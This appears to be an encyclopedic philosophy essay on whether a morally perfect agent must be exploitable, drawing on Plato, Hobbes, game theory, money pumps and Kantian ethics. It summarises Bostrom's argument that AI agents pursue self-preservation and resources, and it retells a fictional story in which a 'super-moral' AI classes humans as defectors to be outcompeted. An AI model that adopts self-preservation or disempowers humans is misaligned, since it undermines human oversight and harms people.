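# Must a morally perfect agent be exploitable?

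## The objection and the main reply

A morally perfect agent always does what morality requires. Philosophers since Plato have asked how such an agent would fare among people without scruples, and the same question now arises for machines. For example, a doctor has $12,000 in savings and spends $1,000 of it a month treating patients who cannot pay. Her neighbour learns that she never turns down a request. Every month he asks her for $1,000, which he does not need and does not intend to repay, and she gives it to him. Her savings would have kept the clinic open for a year, but they run out after six months.

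The doctor is exploitable: others can predictably gain at her expense because of her dispositions. The neighbour is an exploiter, someone who takes advantage of others' good conduct whenever he gains by doing so. According to the objection, every morally perfect agent is in the doctor's position. "Saintly wuss" is one nickname for such an agent. The argument has four premises:

1. A morally perfect agent helps others, trusts them and refrains from harming them, whatever they do.
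2. Others can find out that it behaves this way.
3. Some of those who find out will use what they know to take from it.
4. The agent then loses the money, time or safety that it needs in order to do good.

Therefore moral perfection defeats itself, or at least cannot last among nasty agents.

That conclusion makes two different claims. Moral perfection defeats itself if perfect conduct brings about less good, by the agent's own standard, than some less perfect conduct would. It fails to last if the agent runs out of resources or is displaced by others, which can happen even if the agent has done nothing wrong by that standard. Suppose the doctor's morality consists of one rule, never to refuse a request. If her clinic closes because she follows it, she has still followed it perfectly, so her moral perfection has failed to last but has not defeated itself.

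Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which is a moral claim. The other three are factual claims that are true in some cases and not in others. An anonymous donor is hard to identify. Exploiters may be rare, though a single neighbour was enough to halve the life of the clinic. The size of the loss also matters, since a neighbour who asked for ten dollars a month would have made almost no difference.

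The main reply starts from the agent's goals. A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something that it wants because it helps with something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion text to a book on artificial superintelligence, compares the two to driving: drivers have many different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. The doctor's destination is the health of her patients, and her savings are the fuel. In the same form as the objection, the reply runs:

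1. A morally perfect agent has kind final goals: it wants others to fare well.
2. To achieve these goals over time, it needs resources, it needs to survive, and it needs to go on having the same goals.
3. Exploiters take these things away or put them at risk.
4. Where resisting an exploiter serves the agent's final goals better than giving in, the agent has reason to resist by its own standard.

Therefore kindness itself supplies reasons to avoid exploitation.

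Each 1,000 dollars that the neighbour takes would have paid for a month of the patients' treatment, so the doctor can refuse him without being selfish. She only has to care about her patients and compare how much good the money would do them and him. This reply does not justify refusing everyone, since the money might do as much good with the neighbour as in the clinic if he were about to lose his home. It also gives her a reason to resist exploitation but not the means. And it does not apply to a doctor whose morality forbids refusal whatever the consequences. The first premise of the objection still holds for her, and anyone who wants to save her from exploitation has to argue that she is wrong about morality.

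The second step of the reply draws on work written to warn about dangerous AI. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources and, if it could, to get rid of anything that threatened it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise treats self-preservation as useful for almost any other goal, and traces the danger to AI systems pursuing their goals rather than to malice. If this reasoning holds for an agent that wants to calculate pi, it is hard to see why it should fail for one that wants to be kind. Someone who accepts it as a warning about badly designed machines has therefore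 already accepted much of the case that a well-designed one would not be easy to exploit.

### Plato, Machiavelli and Hobbes

Plato gives the worry to two speakers in the *Republic*. The first is Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who thinks it is foolish to be just. He argues that the just man always comes off worse in dealings with the unjust. The just man gets the smaller share when a partnership breaks up and pays more tax on the same property. In public office he neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from the treasury, and annoys his friends by refusing to do them unjust favours. In this last case he is no pushover, since he is firm enough to refuse his friends. He suffers because he is honest, so a firmer character would not reduce his losses.

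Socrates anticipates the modern reply. He says that good people take office because the heaviest penalty for declining it is to live under the rule of someone worse, not because they want money or honour. They seek power reluctantly and for instrumental reasons.

Glaucon, the second speaker, makes the case more extreme to find out whether justice is worth having for its own sake. He imagines a perfectly unjust man whom everybody thinks is just, and a perfectly just man whom everybody thinks is unjust. The unjust man gets office, a good marriage and profitable partnerships, while the just man is whipped, racked, branded and finally crucified. Admirers of injustice conclude that it is better to seem just than to be just. Glaucon reports their view without endorsing it, and wants Socrates to refute it. The just man is a poor example for the objection, though people often cite him as the original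 good man destroyed by his goodness. He suffers because nobody knows he is good, whereas the objection depends on others finding out that the agent is good.

Machiavelli is closer to the objection. In chapter 15 of *The Prince* he writes that a man who tries to live up to all his professions of virtue soon comes to ruin among so many who are not good. A prince who wants to keep his position must therefore learn how to do wrong, and do it when necessary. In chapter 16 he explains that a prince who wants a reputation for generosity spends everything he has, then has to tax his people heavily to keep it up, and ends up poor and hated. He adds in chapter 18 that his advice would be bad if men were entirely good. He sometimes argues along the lines of the main reply, as when he says that Cesare Borgia's cruelty pacified the Romagna and so was more merciful than the Florentines' leniency, which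 let Pistoia be destroyed. But on the whole he accepts that the prince who survives is a less good man than the one who perishes.

Hobbes describes the same victim in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* but draws a different lesson. He writes that a man who is modest and tractable and keeps all his promises when and where no one else does makes himself a prey to others and brings about his own certain ruin. Hobbes thinks morality does not require this. The laws of nature, by which he means the rules of reason that lead people towards peace, always oblige a person to want everyone to follow them, but they oblige him to act on them only where he has enough security that others will do the same. Someone who has that security and still breaks the rules is choosing war. A man can therefore refuse to trust cheats, and so survive, without doing wrong.

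Machiavelli and Hobbes agree that a man who is good when others are not will be ruined. They disagree about the first premise, that a perfect agent is kind whatever others do. If the premise is true, the prince must give up some of his virtue to stay safe. Hobbes thinks it is false, which would mean the prince can protect himself without becoming less virtuous.

### Why the question arises for artificial agents

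A morally perfect human is an idealisation. Human kindness tends to come mixed with other traits, such as a trusting temper or a dislike of conflict, so it is hard to tell which trait an exploiter is using. An artificial agent could in principle have the kindness without the other traits. The reason to think so is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim in the same paper that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He does not include wisdom in a richer sense, which might involve caring about the right things.

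Taken literally, the orthogonality thesis is false, as Stuart Armstrong acknowledges in *General Purpose Intelligence*, his defense of it. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent cannot function if its goal is so complicated that checking it takes twenty years. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. Kindness seems to meet both conditions. Armstrong also argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could probably build it with any goal that some human has actually had, and his survey of human motives runs from serial killers to religious saints. He does not claim to have proved this for agents that people could really build.

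The orthogonality thesis allows for a very capable agent that is kind as well as a very capable exploiter, so nobody can assume that a good agent will be slow to notice what others are doing. Some writers think instead that intelligence brings morality with it. Armstrong cites an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality*, on which every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. If that were right, and if intelligent agents acted on it, the objection's third premise would be false among such agents, because there would be no clever exploiters. Bostrom thinks that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare or moral goodness, but that one that cares only about the decimals of pi is no less possible and probably easier to build.

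Showing that a kind agent can exist does not show that it would do well among other agents. Tim Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, suggests that people could give a machine practically any goals, and asks which goals would damage the machine's own prospects of long-term survival. His answer depends partly on how many agents there are. A single agent in charge of everything could steer development wherever it chose, whereas several machines might be subject to something like natural selection. Bostrom, qualifying his own argument, writes that when an agent may have rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. This is awkward for the main reply, because exploitation takes at least two agents, and the reply relies on Bostrom's argument in the setting where he is unsure of it.

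### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model for this setting in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the material payoffs, meaning what each player gets for itself in money, points or resources, with the row player's payoff first.

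| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So you get more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

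The doctor in the opening case behaves as an unconditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds against an exploiter who always defects, such an agent scores 0 points and the exploiter scores 50. Two unconditional cooperators would score 30 each, and two exploiters would score 10 each. The exploiter's high score therefore depends on meeting good agents.

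However, these numbers may not measure what matters to a good agent. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that someone with an impulse towards altruism or fairness does not face the payoffs in the table, because such a person prefers mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner. If the agent cares about the sum of both payoffs, for example, mutual cooperation is worth 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperation is then the better choice against both a cooperator (6 to 5) and a defector (5 to 2). Such an agent gives an exploiter 5 points in a single round without making a mistake by its own standard.

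The essay restores the dilemma by replacing the other player with an alien that cares only about sorting pebbles. The good agent sees no value in sorted pebbles, so it gives no weight to the alien's winnings. If the figures in the table now stand for the moral value of each outcome by the agent's own standard, a perfectly good agent has the same reason to defect that a selfish player had before. The doctor's neighbour falls between these two cases, because his welfare counts but the money does much less good with him than it would in the clinic.

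An agent that cares about the sum may still have reason to refuse an exploiter if refusal changes what the exploiter does next. Suppose that one round of defection by the agent makes the exploiter cooperate from then on. That round yields a total of 2 instead of the 5 from giving in, a loss of 3. Every later round yields 6 instead of 5, so the agent makes up the loss after three more rounds and is ahead from the fourth. Against an exploiter who never changes, refusal loses 3 points in every round with no later gain within the game, so an agent that counts only the sum will keep giving in.

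## What it means to be exploited

An agent that cares about the sum of both payoffs can cooperate with an exploiter in every round, score nothing itself, and still do the best it can by its own standard. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the word means. People use it for at least four things:

- Low payoff: one party cooperates, the other defects, and the one who cooperated gets the worst material payoff.
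- Money pump: someone accepts a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
- Coercion: someone gives something up because another person threatens to make her worse off if she refuses.
- Unfair advantage: someone gets less out of a deal than she fairly should, even if she gains from it.

The doctor and her neighbour are a case of low payoff, and so is a flatmate who always washes up for someone who never does. The other three senses need more explanation.

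### Money pumps, threats and unfair deals

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a new professor who can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

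A professor who knows the dean's plan can avoid paying. She sees that accepting B would lead her to pay for A, so she keeps C, which she prefers to having A and less money. Gustafsson therefore reorders the offers so that her preferences make her pay despite her foresight. She now starts with A, and the dean first asks for $20 to let her keep it for good. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that, C for free. She knows that she would accept C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So her choice at the start is between B and A less $20. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

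Coercion does not require any such fault. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, a shopkeeper pays $100 a week to a man who threatens to bomb her shop. If he had instead offered to clean the shop every night for the same $100, she could have refused and been no worse off than before. Refusing the threat would leave her worse off, and if the shop is worth more to her than the payments, paying may be perfectly rational.

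The philosopher Alan Wertheimer is the main source for the idea that a person can gain from a deal and still be exploited. On his account, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of her. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if she had met nobody, since the water saves her life, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price. Whether the seller has harmed her depends on which of these alternatives we use for comparison.

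It is harder to say what a fair price is. An equal split of the gains is the wrong standard. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9% of the total gain from the sale, so by that standard she would be the exploiter. Wertheimer proposes the price the water would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is under special pressure or lacks information the other has. Critics reply that pressure is not always unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and the seller does her no wrong. But we don't need a complete theory of fair prices to accept that the hiker has both gained and been cheated.

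The doctor is a difficult case for this account. The older entry says that it would be odd to accuse a hospital of exploiting its volunteers, and suggests that exploitation needs both an uneven result and a defect in how the deal came about. If the doctor gives freely and knows exactly what her neighbour is like, he may not be exploiting her in Wertheimer's sense, though he certainly would be if he lied about needing the money. The philosopher Robert Goodin defines exploitation as playing for advantage where doing so is inappropriate, which seems to cover the neighbour whether or not he lies.

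### Coherent preferences and low payoffs

An agent can be exploitable in one of these senses and not in the others. The agent that ranks outcomes by the sum of both payoffs has no cycle in its preferences, so the dean's trick would not work on it. But it gets the worst material payoff in every round against someone who always defects.

The professor with her three contracts is the opposite case. She could be a miser who has never done anyone a favour and still be vulnerable, because her preferences are circular.

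A money pump also has to take something the victim cares about. In Gustafsson's set-up, the description of an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent, and the payment must leave her worse off in one respect and the same in all others. The $60 meets this condition if the professor cares only about her own job and bank balance. If she cared about the dean's money exactly as much as her own, giving him $60 would not leave her worse off by her own standard, though burning it at his prompting would.

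### Which loss the objection needs

Suppose a woman has $1,000 to spare and her greedy cousin asks for it. He would have asked even if he didn't need it, and he will never pay it back. But he is too poor to heat his house, and the money would get him through the winter. The woman counts everyone's welfare equally. Suppose the $1,000 would add roughly 2 units to her welfare if she kept it, or 10 to his if she gave it to him. If she gives it to him, she is $1,000 poorer, but the outcome is 8 units better by her standard than if she keeps it.

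Now suppose the doctor's neighbour, who does not need the money, gets 2 units of welfare from it, while her patients would have got 10. Her gift makes the outcome 8 units worse. Each woman has lost $1,000 to a greedy man because she is generous, but only the doctor's loss makes the outcome worse by her own moral standard.

As with the hiker, the woman's loss of moral value is the difference between what her conduct brings about and what she could have brought about by acting differently. If she could have sent the $1,000 to a stranger who would have gained 30 units from it, she loses 20 units by giving it to her cousin. Later effects also count, such as other greedy relatives hearing about the gift.

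The objection works only if the loss is of this kind. Its conclusion is that moral perfection defeats itself, but an agent that pays for something it values more than the money has not defeated itself. According to the fourth premise, the agent needs money, time and safety in order to do good, so losing them matters to the argument only if less good results.

Someone might reply that material loss is enough, since an agent that keeps losing will eventually have nothing left. This supports the objection's other claim, that good agents do not last. But a firefighter who dies rescuing ten children has not lasted either, and nobody thinks this counts against her morality. Failing to last would count against the doctor's morality if her patients went untreated after she ran out of money, or if the clinic passed to someone who overcharged them. In these cases, her failure to last is a problem because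 of the moral value lost afterwards.

Unfair treatment alone does not amount to exploitation. Suppose the hiker is a surgeon with years of operations ahead of her. By her own standard she should buy the water, even though the seller is wronging her. If her moral theory counts unfairness as bad in itself, she still has to weigh it against the lives she will save.

### Would a capable agent avoid exploitation?

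*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines a precise version of the idea that a sufficiently capable agent would not let anyone exploit it. On this version, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to those of humans, will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. If we use money in place of utility, a fair coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3.

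A mathematical theorem says that an agent behaves in this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both.
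- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

The argument then needs the premises that an agent that violates any of these axioms is open to a money pump, and that artificial general intelligence will not be open to money pumps. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Without it, the conclusion would be of little use. He rejects all three premises.

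The premise about the axioms fails for continuity. Suppose someone prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get $2 instead of $1. She violates continuity. If she holds a ticket that pays $2 but carries some risk of death, she will pay a penny to exchange it for a safe $1.99, whether the risk is 10% or one in ten billion. This may be strange, but each penny removes a risk, so she has not suffered a sure loss. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitability". Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, also finds only something close to such an argument for continuity.

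Kind agents might well violate this axiom. Bales imagines a system designed to promote wellbeing which counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it, however small. Bales thinks that even this system would probably not give £100 to someone who promised infinite benefits in return, because the person might be lying and there would be a better way to spend the money in pursuit of infinite benefits.

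Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a different objection to the same argument. He says that none of the theorems usually cited for it shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing options that are worse for it than others available. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, gives the conditions under which we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, and is not about losses. Bales himself still accepts the weaker claim that making a system capable will probably push it towards avoiding sure losses, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

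Even a system that avoided every sure loss could still be exploited. Bales points out that people rarely take advantage of each other by finding cycles in each other's preferences. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and states threaten to use force. All of these methods work on agents that satisfy every axiom. Many organisations also do well without satisfying the axioms. Suppose a board has three members, and Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A majority of the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because few people can profit from such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

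Bales's objection to the third premise matters most for the good agent. He describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Although this looks like a money pump, the pennies were well spent if the person most wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. With enough freedom in choosing the utilities, we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. For example, the doctor who never refuses a request maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every request she grants and 0 to everything else.

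So an agent can avoid money pumps and still be generous to a fault. It can satisfy all four axioms and hand its last dollar to whoever asks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes ways to penalise incoherent behaviour in language models, makes the same point about its own method, that coherence does not restrict which objective a model's behaviour serves. This weakens both the defence that a good agent would be too intelligent to let people take advantage of it and the charge that an agent who gives too much must be irrational.

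### Being exploited because one is good

Every finite agent can be exploited sometimes. A selfish shopkeeper pays a man with a bomb just as a kind one does, and a selfish investor loses money to someone with better information. These cases don't count against being good. The objection needs the stronger claim that a morally perfect agent must be exploited because it is good. To test a case, we can imagine an agent with the same abilities and information but less concern for others, and ask whether it would have lost as much.

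Some losses do pass this test. A patient who pretends to be poor can get free treatment from the kind doctor but not from a selfish one. Her kindness leads to this loss only because she believes something false, and she could check. But suppose that one patient in a hundred is lying, that the treatment costs $500, and that checking a patient's finances costs $20. For every hundred patients, she would spend $2,000 to save $500. A doctor who wants to treat as many people as possible will therefore choose not to check, knowing that this leaves her exploitable, because she can do more good that way.

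The best argument that a morally perfect agent must be exploitable comes from duties that apply whatever the other person has done. Suppose morality requires us to help people in need regardless of how they came to be in need. A man who knows this can gamble with his savings, keep the winnings if he is lucky, and rely on his neighbours if he is not. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because others will bear part of the cost. *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) calls such obligations "come-what-may" duties and argues that disadvantaged people can exploit those who have them. In this case the neighbours are exploitable because they are good, and the more reliably they help, the safer his gamble becomes. Knowing exactly what he is doing would not protect them, because they would still have a duty to help.

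The obvious remedy, limiting the duty to people who are not responsible for their own trouble, seems too harsh. Many people think that if a woman jumps off a boat and immediately regrets it, a passing sailor may charge her for the rescue, but not everything she owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate position, on which people may have to bear some of the consequences of their choices, within limits. Such a duty would still protect the gambler from starving, but he would have to pay for part of his losses himself.

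## Whether moral perfection requires unconditional kindness

According to the first premise of the objection, a morally perfect agent helps others, trusts them and refrains from harming them, whatever they do. A moral theory can require one of these without the others. For example, someone might refuse to hit a thief but still lock her door against him. So we have to ask how a perfect agent would treat an exploiter under each theory, such as the neighbour who asks for $1,000 a month that he does not need.

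### Saints

*Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. One kind, the Loving Saint, finds his own happiness in the happiness of others, so he gives gladly. The other, the Rational Saint, wants the same things as the rest of us but gives them up out of duty, and feels the loss. Wolf writes that a moral saint "will have to be very, very nice", and she describes both kinds as patient, charitable in thought and very reluctant to judge people badly.

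Wolf complains that a moral saint would be dull, since someone who spends all his time raising money for Oxfam is not playing the oboe. Her description comes close to the first premise, though she does not say that others would exploit him. A Loving Saint gives up a fishing trip so easily that he may not notice when someone is taking too much. A Rational Saint notices but is used to ignoring what he wants.

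Even so, neither saint has to keep paying the neighbour. Wolf's saint gives people the benefit of the doubt for as long as possible, but not necessarily forever. His life is also dominated by a commitment to the welfare of others or of society as a whole, which includes the patients who will lose their treatment. By the third or fourth payment, a saint who can work out the consequences has good reason to stop.

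In *Saints*, a reply to Wolf, Adams (1984) compares her description of moral saints with people like St. Francis and Gandhi. Such saints offended many people by being very truthful instead of very nice. He thinks a saint needs perceptiveness, courage and independence of mind, and a person with these qualities would probably see what the neighbour was doing and tell him so. *Hip to Be Square* also argues that Wolf's definition does not capture how complex moral saints are.

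Adams's examples are people who became famous for their goodness, though, so his list would leave out any saints whom exploiters ruined early on. He also says that saints can give without holding back because they trust God to provide for their growth and happiness. An exploiter could take a great deal from someone that trusting. If God does not make up the loss, the saint's work may end as the doctor's clinic did.

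### Doing the most good

According to act consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences. On this view, the doctor should refuse her neighbour, and the woman with the greedy cousin should pay for his heating. Both decisions depend on the effects of giving the money, and the character of the person asking matters only insofar as it changes those effects.

A perfect consequentialist cares unconditionally about everyone's welfare, including an exploiter's, but does not help, trust or spare anyone unconditionally. Critics usually worry that such an agent would be too ruthless. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that any kind of act, however mean or savage, could in some situation lead to the best outcome, and a consequentialist would then have to do it.

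Wolf suggests that a utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, would try to hide how saintly his aims are because they make other people uncomfortable. She thinks this would make him hypocritical and condescending. Hiding his aims would also make him harder to exploit, since the objection's second premise requires that others can find out how the agent behaves.

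A consequentialist may still give in every time. For example, the agent that counts only the sum of the payoffs always gives in to an exploiter who never changes. In doing so, it loses points but not moral value.

### The murderer at the door

Kant's ethics seems to support the premise more, because it requires us to meet a high standard whatever other people do. In a 1797 essay, Kant imagines that a murderer asks you whether his intended victim is in your house, and says that you must not lie. If you lie and the victim has slipped out without your knowing, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him, and others might then justly accuse you of causing his death.

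In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) examines the case using two versions of Kant's basic moral principle. The Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on policies that we could want everyone to follow. On her reading, a policy fails this test if it would stop working once everyone adopted it. For example, if everyone who needed cash made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe such promises.

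Lying to the murderer at the door passes Kant's universal law test if he hides his purpose. He has to assume that you don't know what he is planning, or he would not expect an answer. So even if everyone lied to murderers, he would think that you had taken him for an ordinary visitor, and he would believe you. If he announces his purpose, Korsgaard thinks that you may refuse to answer but not lie, unless he tries to force an answer out of you.

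The Formula of Humanity requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out treating people in any way they could not possibly assent to. Suppose you ask me for a loan and falsely promise to repay it. If I know you are lying and give you the money anyway, I am giving you a handout rather than accepting your promise. A lie works only on someone who does not recognise it, so nobody can assent to being deceived. By this standard, it is wrong to lie even to a murderer.

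Korsgaard's solution is to use the formulas at two levels. She borrows the structure from John Rawls, who in his theory of justice first works out what a just society would be like if everyone acted justly, and then asks what to do when some people do not. The Formula of Humanity gives the ideal for ordinary life. When we are dealing with evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and only the Formula of Universal Law, which forbids fewer acts, still applies without exception.

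Korsgaard argues that without a second level, people who live up to the ideal can become tools of evil. The murderer "regards your integrity as a useful sort of predictability", which is how an exploiter regards any good agent. She gives two reasons for lying to him: you have a duty to help his victim, and you owe it to yourself not to let anyone use your honesty for evil. She concludes that a person of good character will tell the lie.

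Many people would say more simply that we may break moral rules when the consequences of keeping them are very bad. Korsgaard objects that this leaves us to guess how bad they must be, and that if very bad consequences are enough, it is hard to say why slightly bad ones are not. Her own exception depends on the other person's methods, so she would allow you to lie to someone who is using deception or force against you, but not just because you disapprove of his aims.

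Korsgaard's argument has an odd result. Suppose a philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find people who deserve his money, and you know what he is doing. Korsgaard accepts that her argument cannot show it would be wrong to lie to him, but she thinks you have no good reason to lie and should tell him you know what he is doing.

*Kantian Maxims and Lying* disagrees with her, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law also commits Kant to an absolute ban on lying. If so, permission to lie to the murderer must come from something other than that formula. But even an absolute ban would not oblige the doctor to pay her neighbour, because she can refuse him without lying. Kant does think we have a duty to help others, but that duty lets us choose whom to help and how much.

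Kant did not think that good people must always avoid force. Korsgaard points out that he drew up laws of war, with peace as the long-term goal, and did not ask nations to adopt a pacifism that would make them easy victims. She says his answer to the harm that may come from keeping to the ideal was faith in a God who has arranged the world so that moral efforts tend to succeed in the end.

### Letting oneself be used

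The duty not to let a murderer use your honesty is a duty to yourself. Hill (1991) asks in *Servility and self-respect* whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. One of his examples is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her friendships as unimportant by comparison, because she believes this is a woman's proper role. If she sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain.

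Hill's answer, as Hay summarises it in *The Obligation to Resist Oppression*, is that a servile person either does not know that she has certain basic moral rights or does not value them properly. Because morality gives everyone equal status, someone who treats herself as less than an equal fails to respect morality, just as she would if she treated someone else that way. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, says that Hill sees this failure as a violation of a duty to oneself.

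If Hill is right, an agent that gives way to others because it thinks it matters less than they do is not morally perfect. But a doctor who gives her neighbour her savings, knowing that he has no claim on them, may not be servile. Hill's argument therefore rules out one motive for giving in, but does not show that giving in is always wrong.

Hay goes further and argues that oppressed people have a duty to resist. She cites a survey of widowed people in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Of the widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows' health and nutrition tended to be especially bad. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Hay says these women had come to believe their interests mattered less than men's. She thinks their society wronged them terribly, and that they also wronged themselves by accepting it.

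Hay argues that our capacity to reason has ultimate value, that oppression can damage it, and that we therefore have a duty to protect it by resisting. This is a hard claim to make about starving people, and she acknowledges that it is controversial. She also mentions a reason that does not depend on duties to oneself, which is that accepting mistreatment can make it seem acceptable to treat others the same way. For example, if the doctor keeps paying, her neighbour may try the same thing at the next clinic.

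Kant does require one kind of unconditional regard. He says we must never hold a wrongdoer in complete contempt, because he can always improve. Hill, in *Respect for Humanity*, similarly says that furious argument leaves room to start talking again, whereas cold contempt does not. But he also thinks that some people, including mass murderers, should not have the full rights and responsibilities of competent and conscientious adults. The doctor can therefore respect her neighbour without trusting him, and she can refuse him angrily as long as she does not treat him as incapable of improving.

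### Reciprocity and the treatment of defectors

Contractualists think that morality consists of principles that people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The doctor and her patients could reasonably reject a principle that required her to pay anyone who asked. Her neighbour does not need the money, so he could not reasonably reject a principle that allowed her to refuse him, but he could reasonably reject one that allowed her to leave him to bleed to death on her doorstep, however greedy he had been.

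Other theories put more weight on reciprocity. On Hobbes's view, for example, a good person can make cooperation conditional on others cooperating too. Such theories make the agent hard to exploit, but they don't easily explain what we owe to infants or to people too ill to give anything back.

A short story set at the fictional company ExxenAI gives an extreme version of the idea. Two employees talk to an AI system in which they have strengthened the concepts of reason and morality. The system tells them that moral agents are good at coordinating and at finding the truth together, and so gain disproportionate influence over the future. A "super-moral" AI would follow rules that it could want others to follow. It would cooperate with its own copies, sometimes without expecting anything in return, and make deals with other principled agents with different aims. It would also limit the influence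 of defectors, who do not follow such rules.

This agent is not easy to exploit. But when an employee asks whether humans would count as defectors, the system says yes, because they routinely break even their own laws. It says there would be no need to kill them, since they might die out anyway if AIs outcompeted them for work and bought up the land.

The employees then train a second system to criticise the first. One criticism is that a rule of consistency does not determine what an agent should aim at, so an agent with horrible aims could follow it. Another is that the theory does not fully specify how moral AIs would treat agents outside their system. AIs with different sets of laws might each see the others as defectors and go to war. And if humans cannot meet the standard, it is doubtful that they are obliged to, which is a reason for mercy.

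The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that moral agents would gain influence. The critic's point still applies to any theory that allows a good agent to act against defectors. Such a theory needs criteria for who counts as a defector, limits on how far the agent may go, and a way for defectors to regain its trust. The doctor may stop paying her neighbour, but his greed does not entitle her to take his house. None of this supports unconditional kindness, because an agent can show restraint toward defectors without giving them whatever they want.

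### Generosity, justice and courage

Virtue ethics starts from the character of a good person, and it counts justice and courage as virtues alongside generosity. In book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a generous man does not give to just anybody, because he wants to have something left for the right people at the right time. The generous man also looks after his property, since he uses it to help others. This is the main reply to the objection, and it is part of Aristotle's account of generosity itself. In his discussion of anger, Aristotle adds that it is slavish to put up with insults to oneself and one's friends.

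Aristotle admits that the generous man is easy to cheat, because he cares little about money and is bothered more by failing to spend it when he should than by spending it when he should not. But he would not pay the neighbour month after month while his patients went without treatment, because that would be neither generous nor just.

### Pacifism

Strict pacifists refuse to use violence whatever others do, so they accept at least part of the premise, but they do not have to accept the rest. A pacifist can lock her door, go on strike, refuse to pay a tax or tell everyone what an exploiter has done. Gandhi's campaigns against British rule relied on withdrawing cooperation, which an unconditional cooperator would not do.

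Whether pacifists are defenceless is partly a factual question. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attribute this mainly to people being more willing to join a nonviolent campaign. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 members, about 150,000 more than the average violent one.

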